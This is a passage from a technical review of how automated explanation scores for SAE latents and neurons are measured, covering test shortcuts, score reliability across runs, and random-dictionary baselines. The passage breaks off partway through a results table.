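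Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that the fault lies in how the test samples excerpts, not in the use of correlation. For neurons from vision and language models, they took the concept that best fitted each neuron, made it too broad by adding random inputs until its size doubled, and checked whether the score fell. With uniformly sampled inputs, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons. When half of the inputs came from the top activations, it fell for only 60%. A sample full of strong activations mostly tests whether the description covers them, so a description that is too broad will pass.

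Several other measures fail this test mainly on neurons that fire rarely, which matters for SAEs because training pushes latents to fire rarely. Oikarinen and colleagues add that passing their tests is "necessary (not sufficient)" for a measure to be reliable.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall". Six of the nine authors had worked on the original scoring method. They warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, because a broad description then covers more text on which the latent does not fire. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the scorer would have been extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper method that describes latents as patterns of tokens and cannot express more abstract concepts.

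### Testing what the neurons do

A description can be right about where a neuron fires and still mislead about its role in the model. Huang and colleagues therefore built tasks that depend on the concept in a description. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with its value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

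The researchers built two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. For each concept, they ranked neurons by the score of a matching description and swapped the values of the top-ranked neurons as a group. They compared these groups with random neurons and with neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words.

On most tasks, neurons picked by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as random ones. The number neurons changed them more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons picked by their activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best followed the words accounted for 80% of the effect, so the experiment could detect a causal role where one existed.

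The researchers found no task on which a single neuron changed the answer. This may be as much because networks spread concepts over many neurons as because the descriptions were bad. Testing a limited set of tasks also cannot prove that the neurons have no causal role. But using these descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would usually have worked no better than choosing at random.

### From neurons to latents

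These results concern neurons and do not automatically apply to SAE latents. A neuron is part of the model, so if it does not activate on text that fits its description, the description is wrong. A latent is learned by an SAE and may itself be defective. For example, "harmful requests" might be the right description of a latent that fails to activate on many harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate the two problems in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the description. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fired and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. This measure is close to precision in the neuron audit, except that the texts must resemble real examples instead of fitting the description.

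In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had a SAEBench explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two measures across all tested latents was only 0.24. Poor writing by the language model does not seem to explain why some texts failed to activate a latent. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of those texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

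This result is much milder than the one for neurons, since about 94% of the high-scoring latents fired on more than half of the new texts. But Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of their sample, because those latents either fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. These exclusions may have favoured simpler latents.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It fell with size in the smaller SAEBench dictionaries too, where Karvonen and colleagues had found that explanation scores generally rose with size. A developer who chose a larger dictionary for its better explanation score could therefore get less reliable latents.

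### The middle view

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs often score about as well on a language model with random weights as on a trained one. They conclude that the usual statistics are "useful but insufficient proxies" and that researchers should routinely report randomised baselines. Their claim is that a high average score cannot show that SAEs learn anything meaningful from trained models, not that SAEs fail to do so. On this view, the statistics become informative when developers also report what a bad dictionary would score, how much the numbers vary and exactly how they ran the test.

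van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the variation. They rescored latents while changing one choice at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

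where the "between" variance comes from lasting differences among latents and the "within" variance from changes in the same latent's score. A value near 1 means that the score mostly reflects the latent, and a value near 0 that it mostly reflects the conditions of the test. For detection scores on Pythia-160M, a small research model, the ICC was 0.82 when only the wording changed and 0.18 when the random draw changed. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

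Averages were steadier. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, though the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The steadier averages are compatible with Chanin's finding that a dictionary's average score barely changes between reruns. Random errors in individual latents' scores mostly cancel out when many are averaged, but the effect of changing the text may not.

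In these experiments, the test settings together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. Two papers' scores may therefore differ because of their settings. Van der Ben and colleagues still want to use the scores, because no other method explains latents on this scale, but they want more caution and fuller reporting.

The three views lead to different conclusions about Paulo and colleagues' median fuzzing scores, which were 0.76 for the larger Gemma dictionary, 0.73 for the smaller one and 0.55 for a random SAE. Someone who takes the scores as a measure of quality could conclude that both trained dictionaries are good and the larger is slightly better.

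A sceptic would conclude from good scores only that the SAEs beat a weak baseline. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values, and these averaged 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Someone with the middle view would accept that the trained dictionaries' latents are easier to describe than the random SAE's. They would not rank a score of 0.76 above one of 0.73 until someone had repeated the test with other text and other draws. They would draw no conclusion about whether the latents match the model's features. They would also want a partly random dictionary scored under the same settings. If it scored 0.75, they would no longer treat 0.76 as evidence of successful training.

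### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that experiments can check, such as whether an explanation score reflects the latent or the test. The example of the years shows how the choice of excerpts can hide an error. A scorer might also do well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates such shortcuts using a scorer trained on blank descriptions.

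Whether random dictionaries fail may depend on whether researchers randomise the language model, the whole SAE or only part of the SAE.

Counts of dead and dense latents, and rates of splitting and absorption, are meant to reveal problems that explanation scores miss, but they can do so only if they track real defects. Some dense latents may represent something the model uses, and dead latents can hide absorption, as they probably did in the early ReLU SAEs.

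The views also differ on what an average shows about a whole dictionary, since it leaves out most of the rare latents. An average is also weak evidence about any particular latent. Someone who wants to use a latent to detect harmful requests needs to know how often that latent misses them, and a good average over a thousand others does not show this.

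## Whether a score reflects the latent or the test

Scoring a description requires a test. Whoever builds the test chooses the texts, cuts them to length, marks tokens if the test needs marks, and decides how many of the texts the latent should fire on. These choices can reveal the answers, and they can make the same latent score well in one run and badly in the next. An outside reader of a published score needs to know how much of it comes from the latent and how much from the test.

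### Passing a fuzzing test without the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, published in October 2026, Xupeng Chen looked for explanation-free rules, which answer a test without using the description or even the words of the text. Chen took 500 random latents from one GPT-2 dictionary on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their descriptions and scores. The tests were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored for these latents. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the scorer in 500 runs, Llama 3.1 70B in another 500, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one.

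Each latent has 25 test texts and fires on 20 of them. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time, so Chen used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on texts where the latent fires and texts where it doesn't, and so scores a constant answer at 0.5. The language models averaged 0.838, while answering "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark scored 0.979.

The rule works because of how the code builds the texts. Where the latent fires, Neuronpedia stores a 17-token window around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of these windows. The code marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which almost always includes the ninth. Where the latent does not fire, the code marks positions at random, but it resets the random number generator for each text, so the marks fall in the same places every time and almost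 never in the centre. A reader could therefore pass the test without understanding the text, by checking whether the ninth token is marked.

The number of marks also reveals whether a text is active or silent. In each silent text, the code marks as many tokens as the latent fires on in an average active text, rounded up. In active texts, it marks only the stronger activations. So silent texts average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

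Neuronpedia keeps the texts, the activations and the scorers' answers, but not the marks. Chen had to rebuild the marks from the code and infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the positions of the marks in the silent texts were truly random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would hit the centre about 21% of the time. The centre rule would then score only 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks fall, so its score of 0.969 is the safer figure.

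Chen also derived a ceiling for rules that use only the marks. Let *P*₊(*m*) be the probability of a pattern of marks *m* in texts on which the latent fires, and *P*₋(*m*) the probability in texts on which it doesn't. The balanced accuracy of any such rule is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\sum_m \left|P_+(m)-P_-(m)\right|\right)$$

If the code marks both kinds of text in the same way, the sum is zero and the rule does no better than chance. But delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring code, always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a silent text and marks that token in only 4.3% of active texts. A rule that checks only this position can therefore score at most ½(1 + 0.957), or about 0.978. When Chen built test items with delphi, the rule "yes, unless the 25th token has a mark" scored 0.978.

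Delphi also uses the same random seed to choose texts for the explainer and for the test, so for every latent that Chen examined, 10 of the 50 test texts were also among the explainer's examples. This overlap could raise the score of a description that merely lists those examples.

Longer windows do not solve the problem. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scored only 0.552 on them. The counting rule still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this comparison covers only 27 runs on 12 latents.

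### A shortcut in simulation scores

OpenAI's simulation test has a different weakness. It mixes excerpts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones and computes a single correlation over all their tokens. A scorer can therefore earn credit for recognising the strong excerpts, even if it has no idea which tokens in them matter. Chen separates the two skills by splitting the correlation:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}$$

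Here the "within" correlation is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average from both, and the "between" correlation is the correlation between those averages. *B* is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and *B̂* is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer predicts a single value for each excerpt, *B̂* is 1 and the second term is zero, but the score can still be as high as √*B*.

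For 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, √*B* averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The flat predictor must be given the true average of each excerpt to reach 0.288. But OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scored 0.227. This rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts, so it cannot have used the rule. The result shows that a score of 0.160 requires little token-level information. GPT-4's predictions did contain some, since their correlation within excerpts averaged 0.143. The shortcut also matters less for high scores, because 0.8 is far above the score of flat predictions on a typical neuron.

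The simulation test would be even easier to pass on Neuronpedia's cropped windows, where predicting activity only on the centre token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

### Whether the scorers take the shortcuts

A language model might ignore these cues and work from the description. To test this, Chen looked for stored fuzzing items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 latents had only 16 such items per scorer. In 11 of them the latent fired but the centre had no mark, and the scorers correctly accepted 9 or 10. In the other five the centre had a mark but the latent did not fire, and the scorers correctly rejected all five.

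It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They tended to do better on latents where the counting rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have used the count, or some latents may be easier for both the scorers and the rule. Paulo and colleagues found that random descriptions score 0.51 on fuzzing, about chance, which suggests that scorers mostly use the description, at least in that set-up.

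Chen's other experiment removed the position cue. For 49 latents, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the latent's peak activation could fall anywhere in the window, and added random windows. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Most of the 0.331 came from predicting the right tokens within a window, not from telling active windows from random ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

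Descriptions therefore carry information about latents, and scorers can use it. But the size of a score depends on the test. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's cropped texts and scored lower on the natural windows for 44 of the 49 latents. The window length and the mix of texts also changed, which may explain part of this drop.

The order of the latents changed less. The rank correlation between scores on cropped and natural texts was 0.73, and the correlation between scores on cropped texts and the centre rule's success on each latent was 0.51. Chen had decided in advance to call the crops harmful if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first, and it was not. This is weak reassurance, because on artificial rankings the same test detected a distortion only when the crops contributed at least 60% of the score. It could have missed a milder reshuffling of the latents.

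The crops are a bigger problem for anyone who trains a scorer on them. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts and descriptions of 360 latents. On 100 other latents, its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.526. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438. On natural windows, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

A fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret alone. It is evidence about the descriptions if the same scorer does much worse with shuffled descriptions and no rule that ignores the descriptions does as well on the same items.

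### The floor of SAEBench's score

In SAEBench's detection test, the scorer gets plain text, so it cannot apply rules about marks. Chen rebuilt the test's windows from the code and found that 180 of 200 had the peak in the centre, but the scorer cannot tell where the peak is without marks or activations.

As described earlier, the scorer sees 14 windows, of which 4 come from the latent's activations and 10 are random, and the score is the share it gets right. A rare latent will usually fire on none of the random windows. A scorer that always answers "does not fire" is then right about 10 of the 14:

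$$\frac{10}{14}\approx 0.71$$

This floor changes with how often the latent fires. If it fires on a share *q* of the random windows, always answering "does not fire" scores 10(1 − *q*)/14 on average, and always answering "fires" scores (4 + 10*q*)/14. Both score 0.5 at *q* = 0.3, and above that, always answering "fires" scores higher. For example, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens, spread evenly through the text, would fire in about 89% of windows of 21 tokens, so always answering "fires" would score about 0.92.

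A score on this test is thus easy to misread as a grade out of 1. Chanin's average of 0.839 for a large Gemma dictionary means that the scorer got 11.7 of the 14 windows right. If the latents are mostly rare, a scorer that never looked at the text would get 10. On a scale where 0 is that floor and 1 is perfect, the dictionary scores

$$\frac{0.839-0.714}{1-0.714}\approx 0.44$$

Real scorers do not always predict "does not fire", so a useless description can also score below the floor. In a smaller version of the test run by Chanin, an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as a trained one, averaged 0.694. The trained SAE averaged 0.790.

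Most of the points in this test come from the random windows, which EleutherAI acknowledged are a weak test of a description's precision. Balanced accuracy would lower the floor to 0.5 for every latent but would not make the random windows harder.

### Repeating the test on the same latents

Even a test without shortcuts is of limited use if a latent's score changes each time the test is run. In a July 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation on SAEs for Pythia-160M and the multilingual Swiss model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment and always used Gemini Flash as the scorer.

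They compared four bodies of text, from general web pages to computer code, and two explainers. They had a language model reword each description three times. For each latent, they also made five random draws of ten texts from the hundred that activated it most strongly, and wrote and scored a new description for each draw.

The table gives the intraclass correlation for Pythia first and Apertus second. It is near 1 when latents keep their scores and near 0 when they don't.

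| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how the explainer phrases a description, as one would hope, but they depend heavily on the texts. For simulation, the reliability across draws of texts is slightly below zero, so effectively zero. One Pythia latent is a bad case. In all five draws, the explainer described it in almost the same words, as firing on algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

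Low reliability across bodies of text can sometimes reflect the latent rather than a fault in the test. A latent for legal language may correctly score well on court documents and badly on computer code. Another Pythia latent fires on infections in ordinary text, and the explainer given only code described it as firing on computer viruses. Both descriptions seem right, and the latent's simulation scores were fairly high on all four bodies of text. But van der Ben and colleagues also found little agreement between scores on two collections of general web text, where specialised latents are a less convincing explanation.

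The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the latents' true scores differ. Suppose each new draw moves a latent's score by about 0.05. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the intraclass correlation is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.80. If their standard deviation is only 0.02, it is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0025), or 0.14, even though the test is as noisy as before.

Something like this seems to have happened with detection. The test used ten active and ten random texts per latent, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. Within each draw on Pythia, the standard deviation across latents was between 0.05 and 0.06. Most latents therefore differed by only about one answer, and a test with so few texts had little chance of ranking them reliably. The fuzzing scores varied even less, and their averages of 0.51 to 0.57 were barely above chance. Paulo and colleagues' trained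 dictionaries had medians of 0.73 and 0.76, so the poor reliability of fuzzing here may not apply to their version of the test.

The paper describes simulation as predicting the activation of every token, but with the prompt it prints, a model would predict one number per text. If the simulation experiment used that prompt, its scores are not the ones that OpenAI's procedure would produce.

van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores, compared with the design of the SAE. On Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50% of the variation in simulation scores and the body of text for 38%. For detection the figures were 20% and 60%. The SAE's design accounted for 3% or less in every case but one, detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The shares add up to about 100% without the lasting differences between latents, so they compare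 the test's settings with the design and leave the latents themselves out.

SAE design accounts for only a small share of the variation in scores, so a modest gap between two papers' scores is more likely to come from their texts than from their SAEs. This does not prove that the scores are insensitive to SAE quality, because the comparison involved only three designs, all properly trained, and their latents may be about equally easy to describe.

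### Why an average can be steady when its parts are not

Chanin's May 2026 audit seems to show the opposite. Across its five runs on the large Gemma dictionary, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Three other dictionaries, for Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama, had averages between 0.820 and 0.868, with standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004.

The two results fit together because Chanin measured the average of 1,000 latents. If the scores of *n* latents vary independently with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard deviation of their average is

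$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 1,000 latents, √*n* is about 32, so a standard deviation of 0.004 in the average corresponds to about 0.13 for a single latent, or nearly two of the 14 windows. Some of this variation comes from real differences between latents, since each run drew a new sample. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation of the average fell to 0.002, which corresponds to about 0.06 for a single latent, or nearly one window. These figures are rough, since each rests on five runs, but they show that individual scores can keep changing even when the average is very steady.

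An outsider can therefore check a dictionary's average much more easily than the score of any one latent. Chanin in effect checked the average for the smaller Gemma dictionary, which has about 16,000 latents. SAEBench's public results give it a score of 0.828, and Chanin's five runs averaged 0.820. This gap of 0.008 is smaller than the difference of about 0.012 that would be meaningful between two single runs.

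Averaging removes only errors that differ from latent to latent. If a choice in the test pushes all the scores in the same direction, the average moves with them, however many latents it includes. The averages from van der Ben and colleagues' five draws show both patterns:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
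| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The detection averages barely change, even though the detection scores for individual latents were very unreliable. The simulation averages range from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia, although with more than 200 latents, independent errors should have changed them by only about 0.02.

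The two simulation columns are also similar. Pythia and Apertus are different models with different dictionaries, but both had their best average on the third draw and their worst on the fifth, at nearly the same values. The latents are unlikely to explain this. A more likely cause is something the draws had in common across models, such as a random seed that picked the same ranks from each latent's list of top texts. Someone who ran only one draw could have reported either a decent simulation score for both dictionaries (from the third) or a score below zero (from the fifth).

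A shared shift like this lowers the intraclass correlation, because it counts as a change in every latent's score. It doesn't change the order of the latents, so it cannot explain why the top ten differed so much between draws. The draws therefore changed both the general level of the simulation scores and the ranking of the latents.

Chanin's small standard deviation measures only variation across random seeds. All five runs used the same settings, so it doesn't show how much the average would change with a different judge or a different kind of text.

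It also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested levels they had, and trained each variant three times from different random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that stood out clearly from the differences between training runs and between snapshots of the same run. The explanation score was not one of the seven, four of which measured reconstruction. Repeated scoring could show that a 0.02 gap between two published dictionaries is real, but that gap might be no larger than the one between two copies of the same SAE trained from different seeds.

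### Scoring without descriptions

Apart from the intruder test described earlier, every test so far uses a description of the latent, so a bad score may be due to the explainer, the scorer or the latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose argue that this makes it hard to tell how interpretable the latents themselves are. Their tests, which include the intruder test, don't use descriptions.

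People picked out the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. If they either saw the pattern or guessed at random, the share *p* of cases in which they saw it satisfies

$$p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.65$$

which gives about 56%. With texts from the strongest activations they succeeded 78% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 73%. So even with no explainer to blame, people missed the pattern in a good share of cases, especially when the latent fired less strongly.

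Paulo and Belrose compared their automated scores with the results of people who did similar tasks. This is a more direct check than asking people whether a description fits, because the people and the automated judge both look for a pattern in the texts. The intruder test uses no descriptions, so it removes the variation due to the explainer and the wording, but a good result does not show that a published description is correct. The result still depends on which texts the researchers draw, which was the larger source of variation in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments. A careless set-up could also reveal the intruder, for example by centring only the active texts on their peaks.

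*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) compared fuzzing scores with the ratings of four experts, who judged 100 descriptions for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The rank correlations were 0.56 and 0.60, somewhat below the 0.69 that Paulo and colleagues had found. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, which limits how well any automated score could match their ratings.

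Mercorio and colleagues also proposed a score that does not need a language model as judge. For each latent, they find the latents with the most similar descriptions and the latents that most often fire in the same stretch of text, then measure how well the two lists match. They expect latents with related meanings to tend to fire together, but this sometimes fails. For example, a verb and its object often occur together but mean different things. On Gemma, the best version of this score correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.66, well above fuzzing. On Llama, every version did slightly worse than fuzzing. The comparison also favours the new score somewhat, because they chose the 100 descriptions to cover its whole range, and a wider range usually produces a higher correlation.

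The experts judged each description against the texts that activated the latent most strongly. They would therefore tend not to notice when a description also covers many texts on which the latent never fires, an error the automated tests also miss.

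## Whether a random dictionary scores as well

A fair and repeatable test can still give a high score to a dictionary that has learned nothing useful. Researchers check for this by running the same test on a null baseline, such as a random dictionary. If a trained dictionary scores 0.90 and its random counterpart scores 0.55, most of the trained dictionary's score above chance comes from training. If the random one scores 0.88, nearly all of it comes from other sources, such as patterns in the text. In the earlier Bayes calculation, the baseline shows how easily one kind of bad dictionary gets a high score.

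The meaning of the comparison depends on which part is random. Paulo and colleagues found that an SAE whose weights are all random is easy to beat, as did Chanin. Two other teams used harder baselines. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE as usual. If the scores stay the same after this change, they cannot show that the latents reflect anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE, so unchanged scores in their test cannot show that training that part achieved anything.

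### Random language models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
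| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New noise for every token | Trained |

The re-randomised versions have new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In the control, a word gets a different embedding each time it appears, so a latent has nothing consistent to respond to and should score close to chance.

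They drew 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them. Their main measure was the area under the curve for fuzzing, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The randomised versions' explained variance also tended to be closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The pattern held when some of the SAEs were trained on ten times as much text, and across different dictionary sizes and sparsities.

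With 100 latents, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The spread of fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' larger dictionary suggests a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the Pythia scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14^2}{100}+\frac{0.14^2}{100}}\approx 0.02$$

A gap of 0.03 could therefore easily go unnoticed. The gap between the randomised models and the control is much larger than that.

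The control also helps address Chen's finding that the marks in delphi's fuzzing items can give away the answers. Heap and colleagues ran their tests with delphi, but if the scorer had relied on the marks, the control should have scored well too.

Some faults do lower explanation scores. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for the one-billion-parameter model on only a million tokens, the scores fell sharply in the later layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a similar test to compare neurons in ordinary models with neurons in a model that allows only a few to be active at once. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.565, barely above chance, for the smallest ordinary model.

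An SAE can also reconstruct activations poorly without getting a lower explanation score. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with twice as many latents as activation dimensions and only four active at a time. The standard SAEs had 64 times as many latents as dimensions. The small SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones but had similar explanation scores.

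### Latents that follow a single word

Most of the latents from the random models fire on a recognisable pattern. Heap and colleagues print nine from the randomised versions of the largest model, and in the examples shown each fires on a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". One fires on "trainers", whether the word means coaches, medical simulators or shoes. Another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Two of the three latents they print from the trained model also fire mainly on one word ("security" and "development").

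An SAE can learn such latents from a random network because a word always enters the network with the same embedding. Even after several layers of random weights, the activations contain some information about that word, which a latent can learn to detect. Such a latent is easy to describe and scores high.

To measure how far a latent depends on one word, Heap and colleagues used token-distribution entropy. They took the texts that activate a latent most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If *A*ᵥ is the total for token *v*, then

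$$p_v=\frac{A_v}{\sum_u A_u},\qquad H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent ideas that many different words can express. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Average entropy therefore distinguishes trained from random models whose explanation scores are about the same.

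The control had high entropy in every layer because its latents fired on many unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. Comparing entropy with explanation scores for individual latents of the 6.9-billion-parameter model is more informative. In the randomised versions, latents that fired on a wider spread of tokens tended to have worse scores. In the control, entropy was high and scores were low. Only the trained model had latents that fired on a variety of words and still had high scores, meaning that a description could predict when they fired.

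This is a promising check for outsiders because they can compute the entropy from activations, without a language model as judge. But Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness. A latent that fires on "bank" only when it means a riverbank has zero entropy, even though the model must use context to identify that meaning. A developer could report the share of latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score, but would have to choose a cut-off for each.

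### The 2023 comparison

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues built a random baseline by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the values but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where explanation scores distinguished well between trained and random models.

Bricken and colleagues report that the random model's latents had a higher median automated score than the trained model's. Many of the random latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", which made them very easy to predict. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. When they left out single-token latents, the trained model's latents scored higher than the random model's,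 which scored about as badly as neurons.

A person also rated the trained model's latents higher, but the rating scheme partly guaranteed this. Up to 3 of the 14 points were for whether a latent's effect on the next word fitted its interpretation, and a model with shuffled weights cannot get those points. Similarly, when Claude used a latent's description to pick out the tokens that the latent makes more likely, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.

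Bricken and colleagues argue that such effects are still useful evidence because an SAE learns only from activations, so if a latent's effects make sense, the model must be the cause. Their experiment did find a difference between trained and random models, but not in the average explanation score that developers usually publish.

### Whether a random network is a fair baseline

One objection is that a random network is not really a null baseline because it preserves real structure in the text. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and give a simple argument for it. Suppose an input *x* combines a few active features *z* through a matrix *D*, plus some noise ε. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives

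$$x=Dz+\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

The same few features are active as before and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them.

Random networks may also make data look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network. Before this step, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct data built from sparse features than to reconstruct plain noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, apparently because the network had made both kinds of data fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely. Passing word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. The researchers leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

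The objection is a good defence of SAEs. A latent that detects "trainers" responds to a real property of the text, and an accurate description of it should score highly. But the objection does not support using the score as evidence about what the model has learned. If the words in the text are enough to produce a high score, they could also explain the same score on a trained model.

The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that rare words often correspond to rare concepts, so a network can preserve meaningful structure just by preserving words. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, has no token of its own.

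### Partly random dictionaries

This objection does not apply to the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, because their language model is fully trained. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for their main tests and gave each SAE 73,728 latents. They trained three kinds of partly random SAE on the same data and with the same settings as ordinary SAEs.

In the frozen-decoder version, each latent adds a fixed random direction to the reconstruction, but the encoder still learns when the latent fires. The soft-frozen version lets these directions move, as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stays at or above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). In the frozen-encoder version, a fixed random direction determines what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only the firing threshold and the direction to add.

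GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each SAE, then judged whether each of 100 texts activated a given latent. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, though the paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the latter. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The table shows the other results for the same design, BatchTopK, with an average of 160 active latents.

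| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
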